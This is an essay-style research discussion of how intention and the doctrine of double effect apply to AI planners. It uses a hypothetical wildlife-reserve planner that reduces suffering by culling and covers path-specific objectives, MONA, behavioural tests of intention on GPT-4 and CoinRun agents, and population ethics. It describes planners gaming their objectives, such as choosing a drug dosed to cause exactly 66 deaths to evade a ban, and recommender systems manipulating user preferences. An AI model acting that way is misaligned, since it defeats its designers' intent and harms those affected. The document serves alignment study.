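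This *Knobe effect* is a problem for the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares diverting a trolley from five people towards one person with diverting it from a rare wildflower towards one person. People may be more inclined to say that the second agent intended the death, even though the death seems to be a side effect in both cases. If they call the death intended because they already disapprove of the action, they cannot use the intention to explain why the action is wrong.

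However, disapproval may not be the only explanation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model infers what someone wanted from what they were willing to do. Few people would kill a person to save a flower, so an observer might reasonably suspect that someone who did had another motive.

Ashton and Franklin mention a definition by Quillien and German that could also explain Knobe's result. Under this definition, an agent brought about an outcome intentionally if the agent's attitude towards the outcome caused it. Had the chairman cared about the environment, he might have rejected the harmful programme, so his indifference helped to cause the harm. His indifference did not help to cause the benefit, because someone who cared would have approved the helpful programme too.

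This definition also fits the case of the lethal drug. If the harmless treatment is available, the planner chooses the drug because of its positive attitude towards the deaths, so it kills intentionally. If the drug is the only treatment, the planner would have used it even if it had mildly disliked the deaths. But an agent that cared enough about the 20 animals would have refused to use it, so whether the planner kills intentionally depends on which attitude we substitute for its own.

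Moral views can also enter Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition through the choice of reference set. Someone who thinks killing the 20 animals is wrong has a reason to include the harmless treatment in the set, while someone who sees the deaths as a mercy might compare the drug only with doing nothing.

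## How the objective or a ban on intended deaths changes the plan

The reserve's planner culls animals because its objective is to minimize total suffering, and removing an animal lowers that total. Its designers could change the objective, or keep it and forbid plans with certain intended effects.

One alternative is to minimize average suffering. Multiplying the average by 1,000 keeps the units comparable with the original table:

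U = −(1000w + 0.5K + C)

Another is to maximize net welfare, which counts happiness as well as suffering. If each animal has 4 units of happiness over the period, the objective is

U = (4 − w)N − 0.5K − C

| Plan | Total suffering | Average suffering | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −3000 | −3000 | 1000 |
| Treat disease | −2100 | −2100 | 1900 |
| Sterilize | −1300 | −3700 | −500 |
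| Remove habitat | −1150 | −3550 | −350 |
| Cull | −1050 | −3450 | −250 |

Under either alternative, treatment goes from fourth place to first, and the three plans that shrink the population all score worse than doing nothing.

### Average suffering

This result for the average depends on the animals being identical. Suppose half of them suffer 5 units each and the other half suffer 1 unit each. The average is still 3, but the planner can now lower it by killing the 500 worst-off animals. If killing them costs 50 units, the plan scores −(1000 + 250 + 50) = −1300, which beats a treatment that lowers the average to 2.

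The planner intends these deaths, because doing nothing would score −1250 if the same 500 animals were going to die anyway. It does not intend the decline, because a population of 500 with the original mix of animals would still have an average of 3, so guaranteeing the smaller number would not improve the score. The score would also be the same if 500 animals that suffer 1 unit each replaced the dead ones.

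An unintended decline of this kind can be almost total. If suffering is spread evenly between 1 and 5 units, killing the worst-off remaining animal always lowers the scaled average by about 2 units and adds only half a unit of pain. If the expense stays at 50, the planner keeps killing until one animal is left.

Using the average can also favour preventing births. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 animals are unborn young that would suffer 3.5 units each, while the other 200 suffer 1 each. Sterilization then lowers the average from 3 to 1 and scores −1700, again better than treatment. This could matter for species whose young mostly die within days, if they suffer enough in that time.

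### Counting happiness, or only the living

Under the net-welfare objective, each animal's life is worth 1 unit on balance, so losing 800 animals reduces net welfare by 800 units. When treatment is available, the planner does better by culling than by treating only if each animal has less than 1.3125 units of happiness. If each has between 1.3125 and 3 units, untreated lives are bad on balance, but the planner still does better by treating the animals than by killing them.

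The objective also gives the planner an awkward reason to add animals. A plan that doubled the population for 50 units, leaving every life as it was, would score 1950 and beat treatment, even though total suffering would rise from 3,000 to 6,000.

A designer who thinks that nobody benefits from not being born might count only animals that are already alive. Suppose 500 animals are alive when the planner chooses and another 500 will be born later. Doing nothing scores −1500, because only the first 500 count. Preventing the births for 400 units scores −1900, so the planner has no reason to do it. But killing all 500 living animals for 50 units scores −300, which is better than the −1100 for treating them for 100 units.

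This planner intends the deaths. Killing every adult also prevents births, but that is only a side effect, since the planner would gain nothing from a guarantee that no young would be born. The population falls to zero. If the objective also counted the living animals' happiness, the planner would no longer gain from killing them, provided their lives are good on balance.

Restricting the objective to living animals can also lead the planner to increase total suffering. Suppose a drug lowers the adults' suffering to 1 unit but doubles the suffering of their young to 6. At a cost of 100, the drug scores −600 and the planner prefers it to treatment, although total suffering rises from 3,000 to 3,500. In species that produce many short-lived young, this objective leaves out nearly all the animals the planner affects.

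### Scoring a plan as though the population had not changed

The designers could also keep the original objective but have the planner ignore whatever it achieves through population size. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalizes an idea of this kind from Chris Olah. Its example is a system that maximizes its reward signal while ignoring its effect on the program that computes the reward, so it gains nothing by rewriting the program. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar construction to a program that recommends posts. The program chooses posts by predicting what users would have clicked on if their opinions had stayed the same.

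Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give a general version in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects that reach utility along permitted paths in the causal graph. They designed it for *delicate* parts of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, that are easy to harm deliberately and hard to write a good reward for. Population size seems to be another example, since people disagree about which sizes are better and a planner can easily reduce it.

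To apply the method to the reserve, we choose a default action, work out what the population would be under that default, and use this figure to score every plan. If the default is to do nothing, the population is 1,000 and the objective becomes

U = −(1000w + 0.5K + C)

Treatment scores −2100 and the cull −3450. The pain of dying still counts, because it reaches utility by its own arrow. The path-specific objective is defined as the difference from the default, so treatment gains 900 and the cull loses 450, but subtracting the same number from every score leaves the order unchanged. No path now runs from the plan through N to utility, so the planner has no instrumental control incentive on the population. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as creating an agent that does not intend, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, to use the delicate variable.

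An agent can have no intention of changing something without trying to keep it constant. In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and takes the short way. The path-specific agent is scored as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, though, it takes the short way. Similarly, if a hard winter left 200 animals before the planner chose, the planner would plan for 200.

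The choice of default affects whether the system treats the animals, as well as its incentive to kill them. If the reserve normally culled its animals every year, the default population might be 200, and treatment would score −500, compared with −600 for doing nothing. If the default were below 100, doing nothing would score higher. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to derive the default from a policy the designers trust. If nobody can simulate that policy, they suggest estimating how the variable tends to change, or freezing it at its present value.

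The formula above is the same as the one for average suffering, so it has the same weakness. In the mixed herd, killing the 500 worst-off animals still lowers w to 1 and scores −1300, because the formula fixes the number of animals but not which animals they are. To fix this, the designers would also have to compute w as though no animals had died, and the plan would then score −3300.

Average suffering may also depend on population size, because survivors of a decline often have more food each. A proper path-specific score uses the average suffering there would have been among 1,000 animals, not the average later measured among 200. If the planner used the measured figure, it would again have a reason to reduce the population, this time for the sake of w. Nobody observes the situation that the correct figure describes. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond effects within a single time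 step, experiments cannot generally identify path-specific effects without further assumptions, although a simulator can supply them.

### A drug that also prevents births

Suppose the planner can use a drug that lowers average suffering to 1.8, costs 100 units and also makes most of the animals infertile, preventing 800 births. We assume the drug lowers average suffering directly, not by shrinking the population. Under the path-specific objective, the drug scores −(1800 + 100) = −1900. This beats the ordinary treatment's −2100, so the planner uses the drug, and the population falls to 200.

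Under the original objective, the same drug scores −(1.8 × 200 + 100) = −460. That is better than the cull, so a planner minimizing total suffering would use it too. The next table applies the guarantee test to both planners, with doing nothing as the alternative.

| Guaranteed effect | Doing nothing, total suffering | Doing nothing, path-specific |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3000 | −3000 |
| Population of 200 | −600 | −3000 |
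| Average suffering of 1.8 | −1800 | −1800 |
| Both | −360 | −1800 |
| *Score of the drug, for comparison* | −460 | −1900 |

The planner that minimizes total suffering gives up the drug only if both effects are guaranteed. The two effects form a minimal set, so it intends the decline as well as the relief. The path-specific planner gives up the drug once the relief is guaranteed and is indifferent to the decline. It therefore doesn't intend the decline, even though it gives the same drug to the same animals and prevents the same 800 births.

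The path-specific planner also ignores population growth. If a cure lowered average suffering from 3 to 2 but let the population grow to 1,500, total suffering would stay at 3,000. The planner would still count a reduction of 1,000, and would not pay for contraception to limit the growth.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives clumsy handling. Users' preferences in their simulated recommender system were not stable. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever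 they saw. A wild population also seems unlikely to be stable in this sense, since food, disease and habitat all affect its size.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, had already criticized the earlier recommender design on related grounds. In their example, a game company's program matches new players with opponents so that the players will buy expensive items. The designers tell the program to ignore its influence on how players rank the items. But it may also affect purchases through what players learn about the game, and Armstrong warns that if this learning is statistically related to the rankings, the program can learn to behave as if it were manipulating them. In the discussion of the post, the researchers who developed the incentive concept agreed that a variable can be influenced even when there is no control incentive on it. They had added "instrumental"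 to the name to distinguish the concept from control as a side effect.

Other researchers have defined broader concepts that include side effects. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes *impact incentives*, which cover an agent's tendency to influence something whether or not the influence is useful to it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adopts a more conservative notion of an incentive to influence, which includes cases that the older approach would call accidental. Concepts like these would probably cover the infertility under both objectives. They are better suited to predicting what will happen to the population than to explaining why the planner chose the drug.

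*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, 2025) removes incentives by limiting how far ahead a system optimizes. At each step, training uses the immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which can reflect the overseer's view of the long run. The paper proves that such a system has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but not over later states. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize reward over time, also creates an incentive over later states.

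For the reserve, this would matter most when a plan's benefits come later. If sterilization cost 700 units this year and reduced suffering only in later years, the planner would choose it only if the overseer's approval outweighed the cost. It would then intend the approval rather than the decline, like the landowner whose contract paid him for draining the wetland, though the overseer might well intend the decline. A cull that reduced suffering within the year would be as attractive as before.

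### Banning plans by what they intend

The designers could screen each plan before the planner adopts it, instead of changing the objective. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, express the doctrine in a formal logic of obligation, belief and action. They propose either building a system from scratch with this formalization or adding it to an existing system as a checking layer. The layer can work with both planners and neural networks, as long as the system exposes a few parameters of its model.

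The survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) reports a version with four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend some good effect, no bad effect may be a means to the goal, and the good must sufficiently outweigh the bad. A ban on intended deaths adopts the third condition. We can test the ban on the reserve by asking, for each plan, what the planner would intend if it chose that plan over doing nothing. The objective is again to minimize total suffering.

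The table also includes the toxic drug from the earlier example, which now kills 66 animals instead of 20.

| Plan | Score | Deaths intended? | Decline intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat disease | −2100 | No | No |
| Toxic drug | −2001 | No | No |
| Sterilize | −1300 | No | Yes |
| Remove habitat | −1150 | Yes | Yes |
| Cull | −1050 | Yes | Yes |
| Fertility drug | −460 | No | Yes |

Among the five original plans, a ban on intended deaths rules out the cull and habitat removal, so the planner sterilizes. The population still falls to 200, but the planner kills no animals to achieve this, and its score drops by 250. For someone who objects to killing but not to a smaller population, the ban does what it should. However, it depends on a sensible choice of variables, because the ban would allow the cull if the model treated death and the end of experience as separate variables.

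A ban on intended decline excludes sterilization and the fertility drug as well. The planner then chooses the toxic drug, which scores 99 units more than the harmless treatment. As before, 66 deaths are the most this drug can cause without the planner intending them, and the planner does not intend the resulting decline either. It still chooses the toxic drug if both bans are in force. A planner that could adjust the dose would therefore have a reason to cause exactly 66 deaths.

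Adding the harmless treatment to the reference set closes this gap, as it did for the drug that killed 20. But comparing every plan with every other would not work, because under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition an agent intends an effect only if it prefers its plan to everything in the set. Habitat removal scores lower than the cull, so if the cull is in the set, the planner counts as intending nothing by removing habitat, and the ban allows a plan that causes 300 deaths. The screening procedure would have to test the highest-scoring plan first, delete it from the set if it fails, and then test the next best.

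The survey mentions a more general complaint about double effect, that it permits bad results as long as nobody intends them. Both bans have this problem with the fertility drug if the planner has the path-specific objective, because that planner does not intend the decline.

The designers could extend the bans to oblique intent, which covers side effects that are nearly certain. This would exclude the toxic drug, and it would exclude the fertility drug under either objective. It would not exclude a drug with an even chance of preventing the 800 births, even though that drug prevents 400 on average. To rule out that drug, the designers need to limit the effect itself.

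### Limiting the decline directly

Suppose a rule forbids any plan that would leave the expected population more than 100 below what it would be if the planner did nothing. The rule uses this baseline because a fixed minimum of 900 animals would forbid every plan in a year when the weather was sure to leave only 200. Applying the rule requires a causal model to predict both populations, but it doesn't require knowing what the planner wants.

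| Objective | Rule | Plan chosen | Added deaths | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total suffering | None | Fertility drug | 0 | 200 |
| Total suffering | No intended deaths | Fertility drug | 0 | 200 |
| Total suffering | No intended deaths or decline | Toxic drug | 66 | 934 |
| Path-specific | No intended deaths or decline | Fertility drug | 0 | 200 |
| Total suffering | Decline of at most 100 | Toxic drug | 66 | 934 |
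| Path-specific | Decline of at most 100 | Treat disease | 0 | 1000 |

The limit prevents a collapse under both objectives, but a planner that minimizes total suffering still scores better with each animal lost. It would accept a version of the toxic drug that killed 100 animals, the most the rule allows, and it would benefit from any underestimate of the decline. The path-specific planner has no such reason to reduce the population as far as the limit allows. It scores the toxic drug at −2133, worse than the harmless treatment, because the deaths add pain and bring no credited benefit. The limit also stops this planner from using the fertility drug, whose effect on the population it would otherwise ignore.

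## Judging intention from a trained system's behaviour

All the verdicts on the reserve's planner so far rely on knowing its utility function and its causal model. We can't observe either directly in a trained system. Its designers know what they rewarded during training, but the system may have learned to pursue something else, and its beliefs about causes aren't listed anywhere. People can, however, change its situation and watch how it responds.

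### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching for a change

Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of their definition. They represent a system as a *policy oracle*, which maps each intervention on the environment to the policy the system would follow under it. The system *behaviourally intends* an outcome if it changes its policy when an intervention guarantees that outcome. As in Definition 6, the guarantee may cover several outcomes and apply in only some settings, and it must be minimal. The tester needs a causal model of the environment but need not know the system's utilities.

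Suppose a trained planner culls when it can choose among the five original plans. If it switches to treating disease when the population is certain to be 200 whatever it does, the switch is evidence that it intended the decline. The tester does not have to choose a reference set, because the planner picks its own replacement for the cull. In effect, the test compares the cull with every other plan, so the low cost also qualifies as intended.

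Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two conditions. The system must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it follows the best available policy under every intervention. It must also follow its original policy instead of the alternative only when the original scores strictly higher, so it follows the alternative if the two tie.

The behavioural test can miss an intention when two options tie, as in the example of the toxic drug that kills 20 animals. If those deaths were guaranteed, the harmless treatment would be only as good as the drug. That tie is enough for the subjective definition to count the deaths as intended, but a planner that stuck with the drug in a tie would not change its behaviour, so the test would not detect the intention.

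Few trained systems are likely to be robustly optimal. A planner that had seen only reserves with 1,000 animals might keep culling after learning that the population would be 200 anyway, because it had never learned to use such information. The test would then imply that it did not intend the decline. The test can also attribute intention too readily. A thermostat turns off the heating if something else is sure to keep the room warm, so it behaviourally intends a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it suits systems better the more closely they resemble utility maximizers.

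### CoinRun and GPT-4

In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied the test to two kinds of system. The first was a pair of agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. It still ran to the end of the level when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The other agent had trained with coins in many places, and it stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it. According to the test, this agent intended to get the coin.

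The game had the same goal for both agents, so knowing the goal would not have revealed how they differed. Similarly, if culling had reduced suffering in every reserve a planner saw during training, the planner might have learned to cull even where culling would not reduce suffering.

The second system was GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change in advice, once help was certain, as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

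They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it just agreed that a banana was a good choice, but it kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. In another version, GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" and moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey", as one would expect if "monkey" was an intended means.

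These demonstrations used individual conversations, and Ward and colleagues counted any difference in meaning between two answers as a change of policy. The apple conversation is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 did not stop giving hints whenever the user named a fruit.

### When the guarantee changes something else

In another conversation, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a text containing dangerous technical instructions, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to carry out the procedure, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to give the user dangerous knowledge, since it refused once the user would have that knowledge anyway.

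Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions' purpose until the user named it. In that case, it did not intend to pass on the knowledge, just as Louis did not intend to kill his uncle when he ran over a pedestrian he did not recognise. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text from the start and passed on the knowledge intentionally, but the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. The guarantee test assumes that the extra sentence settles one outcome and leaves the system's beliefs and values otherwise unchanged, but here it probably changed one or the other.

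A planner built on a language model could fail the same way. Suppose it recommends "population management", then drops the plan when told that 800 animals will die that winter anyway. It might have dropped the plan because the deaths were certain or because the message mentioned death. As a control, the tester could tell it only that the plan would kill 800 animals, without saying that they would die anyway. If it also dropped the plan then, its response to the first message would be poor evidence of intention. The tester could also ask it beforehand how many animals the plan would kill. If it answered 800, it almost certainly understood that the plan was lethal.

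### How close a policy comes to the best chance of an outcome

In his thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Filip Cano Córdoba compares a system's policy with other policies it could have followed, without guaranteeing anything. For a given outcome, let P be the chance that the system reaches it under its own policy, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest chances under any allowed policy. The *intention quotient* is

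(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

A quotient of 1 means that the system does as much as it can to reach the outcome, and 0 means that it does as much as it can to avoid it. The difference P_max − P_min measures the system's *agency*, or how much its choices affect the outcome. When agency is low, even a high quotient is weak evidence of intention. For a series of situations, Cano Córdoba averages the quotients and gives more weight to situations where the system has more agency.

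He tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the driver's view. He had programmed the driver to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. In the original sequence, the quotient was 0.73 but agency was only 0.18, too low under his thresholds to draw a conclusion. He then varied the road surface, the view and the pedestrian's caution. With 20 variations added, the quotient rose to 0.84 and agency to 0.5, enough to count as evidence of intention.

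A cautious driver scored 0.14. A reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, which was inconclusive even with 100 sequences. These results match how Cano Córdoba designed the drivers, but he notes that a fuller validation would compare the scores with people's judgments.

The quotient is less useful for separating means from side effects. If Bob's only options are to burn down his garage or leave it alone, burning it down gives the highest possible chance of destroying Alice's car, so the quotient for destroying the car is 1. The cull also has a quotient of 1 for both 800 deaths and 400 units of pain.

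Varying the situation helps only partly. If the marksmen could shoot painlessly at the same price, the planner would choose that, and the quotient for the pain would fall to 0. But if sterilization cost 400 units instead of 700, the planner would sterilize, and the quotient for the deaths would also fall to 0. Averaging each variation with the original cull gives 0.5 for both effects, even though, by the guarantee test, the planner that culled intended the deaths but not the pain.

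The method also leaves out the system's beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 and therefore speeds in slow zones. Its behaviour gives evidence of intentional speeding, although it is only trying to drive at the limit. He argues that the result is still useful for accountability, because the fault is systematic and other road users face the same danger whether or not the car intends to speed.

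### Programs that act without planning

A *model-free* program learns only by trial and error. Once trained, it looks up an action for its current state and takes it. Ashton and Franklin compare this with the fast, intuitive thinking that psychologists call System 1, rather than the slow, deliberate thinking of System 2. They warn that psychologists dispute the distinction, but they use it to question whether intention requires planning. People do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time.

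Ashton and Franklin argue that such a program can have intentions if we consider it together with the environment in which it learned. During training, the program's actions had consequences that brought rewards, and those rewards shaped its policy. Their argument is about how to apply the concept of intention and isn't based on an experiment.

It suggests running the guarantee test during training. Suppose a model-free program learns to cull by trying the five plans and receiving their scores as rewards. We could train a copy in a reserve where the population stays at 200 whatever the program does. Treating the animals would earn more reward there than culling, so the copy should learn to treat them. If it did, that would be good evidence that the original learned to cull because culling reduced the population. It would not show that the original represents the population, or that it would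 now respond to new information about its size.

### What past behaviour cannot settle

Without such experiments, even a long record of a system's choices may not be enough to infer its intentions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that a complete record of a system's choices in one environment can leave its choices in another undetermined. They assume that the system maximizes expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the observed environment.

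In the paper's main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the data equally well, but they make different predictions if a separate drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at a particular value. Under one model, the first treatment then succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%. An observer cannot tell which model the system uses, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

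The guarantee test raises the same difficulty because it depends on what a system would do under an intervention. If the planner had never seen a reserve whose population was sure to be 200, its record of culls might fit several predictions about what it would do there. Records are more informative when they include many cases with the value that the intervention sets, or when they come from several environments. But Bellot and colleagues show that past behaviour cannot rule out any decision if the observer knows only that some part of the environment will change, and not how.

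These results assume that the observer can measure the system's utility. If the system pursues something other than what the observer measures, and the observer doesn't know how the two are related, past behaviour again rules out nothing. The hunter who sells carcasses and the planner that minimizes suffering could both shoot 800 animals every year. An observer could tell them apart only if the situation changed. For example, if the population were guaranteed to be 200, the hunter would keep shooting and the planner would stop.

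Bellot and colleagues do not contradict the behavioural definition, because a policy oracle includes the system's response to every intervention. Ward and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt's result that the full set of responses is enough to recover the causal model. In practice, a tester can try only a few interventions.

### Studies of language-model agents in 2026

Two papers from 2026 measure how language models turn information into actions. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* asks a model to choose one of six responses, which include picking either of two options, vetoing, deferring and recalling an earlier commitment. The experimenters change the situation and decide in advance which response the change calls for, without telling the model. They score only the response, so a persuasive explanation can't raise the score.

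Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested the model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs about its position from its internal activity and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much less value each move had than the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But even after reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45% of moves in situations held back for testing, so the loss figures depend on a rough estimate of those values.

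Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points to see which move the model preferred. Its preference typically settled about halfway through, and almost always before the text announced a clear choice. The reasoning still influenced the choice. When the researchers gave the model reasoning copied from other decisions, its moves tended to follow that reasoning. If a planner based on such a model said it regretted the deaths in a cull, it might already have settled on the cull, so the statement would be weak evidence of its reasons.

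Neither study checks whether the model gives up its plan when an outcome is guaranteed anyway, so neither tests whether the model intended that outcome or merely foresaw it.

### Intentions that guide later decisions

The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose conditions for intending a result Kamm used in the loop case, describes intentions partly by how they shape later decisions. A planner that intends to cull must then work out how to do it, and stops considering plans that conflict with the cull. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes this as filtering options through an existing commitment instead of reconsidering everything at each moment.

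An agent that intends something also keeps working towards it until it meets its aim. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises Cohen and Levesque's formal account, which is based on Bratman's. In this account, agents keep track of whether their attempts succeed but need not intend every side effect they expect. *Towards Responsible AI* describes Cohen and Levesque's *persistent goal* as one an agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or cannot do so. Cano Córdoba's own measure of commitment requires the intention quotient to stay high from some point on, for as long as the outcome is possible but not yet practically certain.

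We can turn these roles into tests for the reserve. The table below shows what the planner's formula predicts, not what any trained planner has done, because none of the studies above gave a system a wildlife objective. Each extra round of shooting costs 50 units. The hunter earns 2 units per carcass and cares about neither suffering nor population size.

| Change in the situation | Planner's score if it shoots | Planner's score if it does not | Planner's choice | Hunter's choice |
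|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of the 800 animals survive the cull | −1100 | −1800 | Shoot again | Shoot again |
| 300 newcomers arrive after the cull | −1250 | −1950 | Shoot again | Shoot again |
| 300 survivors move to a place where they do not suffer | −1100 | −900 | Stop | Pursue them |
| Harmless contraception prevents 800 births for 50 units | −1050 | −650 | Use contraception | Shoot |
| A cure lowers average suffering to 0.5 for 100 units | −1050 | −600 | Use the cure | Shoot |

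If the planner shoots again when animals survive, their deaths probably serve one of its goals. Shooting again does not show which goal, since the hunter does the same, or prove that the deaths were a reason for the original plan. For example, the planner would kill animals that survived the toxic drug if it could do so without any drawback, even where the guarantee test implied that it did not intend the drug to kill.

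Failing to shoot again is also weak evidence about a system's intention. The planner gains only 2.5 units from each extra death, so if fewer than 20 people survived, it would stop because another round would lose more units than it gained. A system might also stop because its policy allows only one decision.

Shooting the newcomers suggests that the planner's goal was not limited to killing the original 800 animals. If it then leaves alone the animals that have moved away and no longer suffer, its goal is probably to reduce suffering rather than to kill animals.

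If the planner switches from the cull to harmless contraception, the deaths were not an end in themselves, though they may have been an intended means while the cull was its best option. If it keeps culling when contraception is available, the deaths may serve some other aim, or the planner may be poorly trained and repeating what it has learned. Similarly, if the planner switches to the cure and leaves 1,000 animals alive, the population decline was not an end in itself.

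A tester can learn more by varying the price of contraception than by making a single offer. The planner should return to culling once the price rises above 450 units, which is 400 more than the cull costs. That difference is half a unit for each of the 800 deaths, which equals the pain of dying. If the planner kept using contraception up to a price of 850, it would be counting each death as a full unit. The tester could learn how much the planner counts each death without seeing the formula, provided the planner valued money as the table assumes.

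The last test is whether the planner rejects plans that conflict with a smaller population. Suppose that after the cull, a donor offers free food that would lower average suffering from 3 to 2 but allow more births. If the population would grow from 200 to 400, total suffering would rise from 600 to 800, so the planner would refuse. If the population would grow only to 250, total suffering would fall to 500, so the planner would accept. A planner committed to a population of 200 would refuse both offers, so only the second offer can distinguish it from a planner that reduces the population solely to reduce suffering.

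## Whether an intended population decline is an intended harm

Even if a tester could show that a planner intended a population to fall, that would not prove the planner had done anything wrong. The doctrine of double effect restricts intending harm, and a fall in numbers does not by itself harm anyone. Whether the decline involves harm depends on what happens to the individual animals.

### What double effect restricts

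One of the four double-effect conditions used earlier to screen plans forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a Catholic formulation that explains this ban by requiring the good effect to follow from the act at least as directly as the bad one in causal order, though not necessarily sooner. A toxic drug relieves the surviving animals directly, whereas a cull relieves suffering only through the deaths, so the cull fails this condition if the deaths count as a bad effect.

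Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine of double effect absolutely prohibit killing an innocent human being as a means. A secular version can be weaker, allowing harm as a means but requiring a better justification for it than for the same harm as a side effect. The weaker version seems more relevant to wild animals, since the traditional prohibition concerns human beings.

The encyclopedia also cautions that intending harm is not always wrong. A surgeon may amputate a leg to save the patient's life while regretting the damage. Double effect also does not excuse every side effect. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that agents must give up some benefit, or accept some extra risk, to reduce the harm they foresee. Even if the deaths in the reserve's cull were a side effect, the planner could avoid all 800 of them by sterilizing instead, which would lower its score by only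 250 units. Walzer's principle would plausibly require it to sterilize.

### Who is worse off

Suppose each animal has 3 units of suffering ahead of it, as in the original table, and some happiness, which the planner ignores. Shooting the animal replaces both with half a unit of pain.

| | 4 units of happiness ahead | 1 unit of happiness ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the remaining life | 1 | −2 |
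| Value if the planner shoots the animal | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Effect of the shooting on the animal | 1.5 worse | 1.5 better |
| Effect of preventing such a life from starting | No animal exists to be harmed | No animal exists to be helped |

Killing an animal with 4 units of happiness ahead harms it by taking away a life worth living. The planner intends the death, so the death is an intended harm.

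For double effect to apply, it should be enough that the agent intends something that is in fact a harm to the victim. A defender might object that the planner's formula has no term for happiness. If a modeller gave lost happiness its own variable, guaranteeing the loss would not change the planner's choice, so the planner would not intend the loss. But this defence relies on the closeness problem again. Terror bombers also gain nothing from the years their victims lose, and nobody excuses them for that reason.

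Killing an animal whose remaining life would be mostly suffering is more like euthanasia. According to the encyclopedia, double effect does not apply when an earlier death would be good for a patient and the patient or a representative agrees, because the death is then a benefit. Kamm argues that euthanasia and assisted suicide are sometimes permissible even though both involve intentionally ending a life. So the planner could intend an animal's death without intending to harm it.

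However, the cull differs from euthanasia in important ways. The encyclopedia stresses consent and considers it paternalistic to assume that a dying patient would welcome death. An animal can't consent, but a vet can examine it and judge whether its future is worth having. The planner doesn't make this judgment. It shoots animals because each one adds to total suffering, and it would shoot a happy animal as readily as a miserable one.

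Euthanasia is also hard to defend when treatment would be better for the patient. Suppose an animal has 2 units of happiness ahead, and its remaining life is worth −1 if the planner leaves it alone, −0.5 if the planner shoots it and 0 if the planner treats its disease. Shooting the animal is better for it than doing nothing, but worse than treating it. The same is true for any animal with between 1.5 and 2.5 units of happiness ahead. Whether a death is a harm can therefore depend on the alternative we compare it with, just as intention depends on the reference set.

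Preventing a birth leaves nobody who could be worse off. Many people accept the *Asymmetry*, the view that it is bad to create an individual with a miserable life but not bad to fail to create one with a happy life. Tomasik (2016) uses it in his argument in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*. Under the Asymmetry, the planner that sterilizes intends a decline without intending any harm.

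Someone who wants as much total welfare as possible would disagree. If each prevented life would have been worth 1 unit, preventing 800 births would make the world 800 units worse, although no animal would have a complaint. The traditional conditions refer to a "bad effect", so one could try to extend them to this loss. But that requires arguing that a world with fewer happy animals is worse, which is a claim about population ethics, not intention.

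A decline can also harm the remaining animals, for instance if predators starve because there are fewer prey. These harms would usually be side effects, since the planner would prefer to avoid them.

### Reducing numbers on purpose

Writers on wild animals disagree about whether people should cause such declines. The thesis *Wild animal suffering and human responsibility* describes positions ranging from never intervening, through genetic modification, to deliberately causing extinction and destroying habitats.

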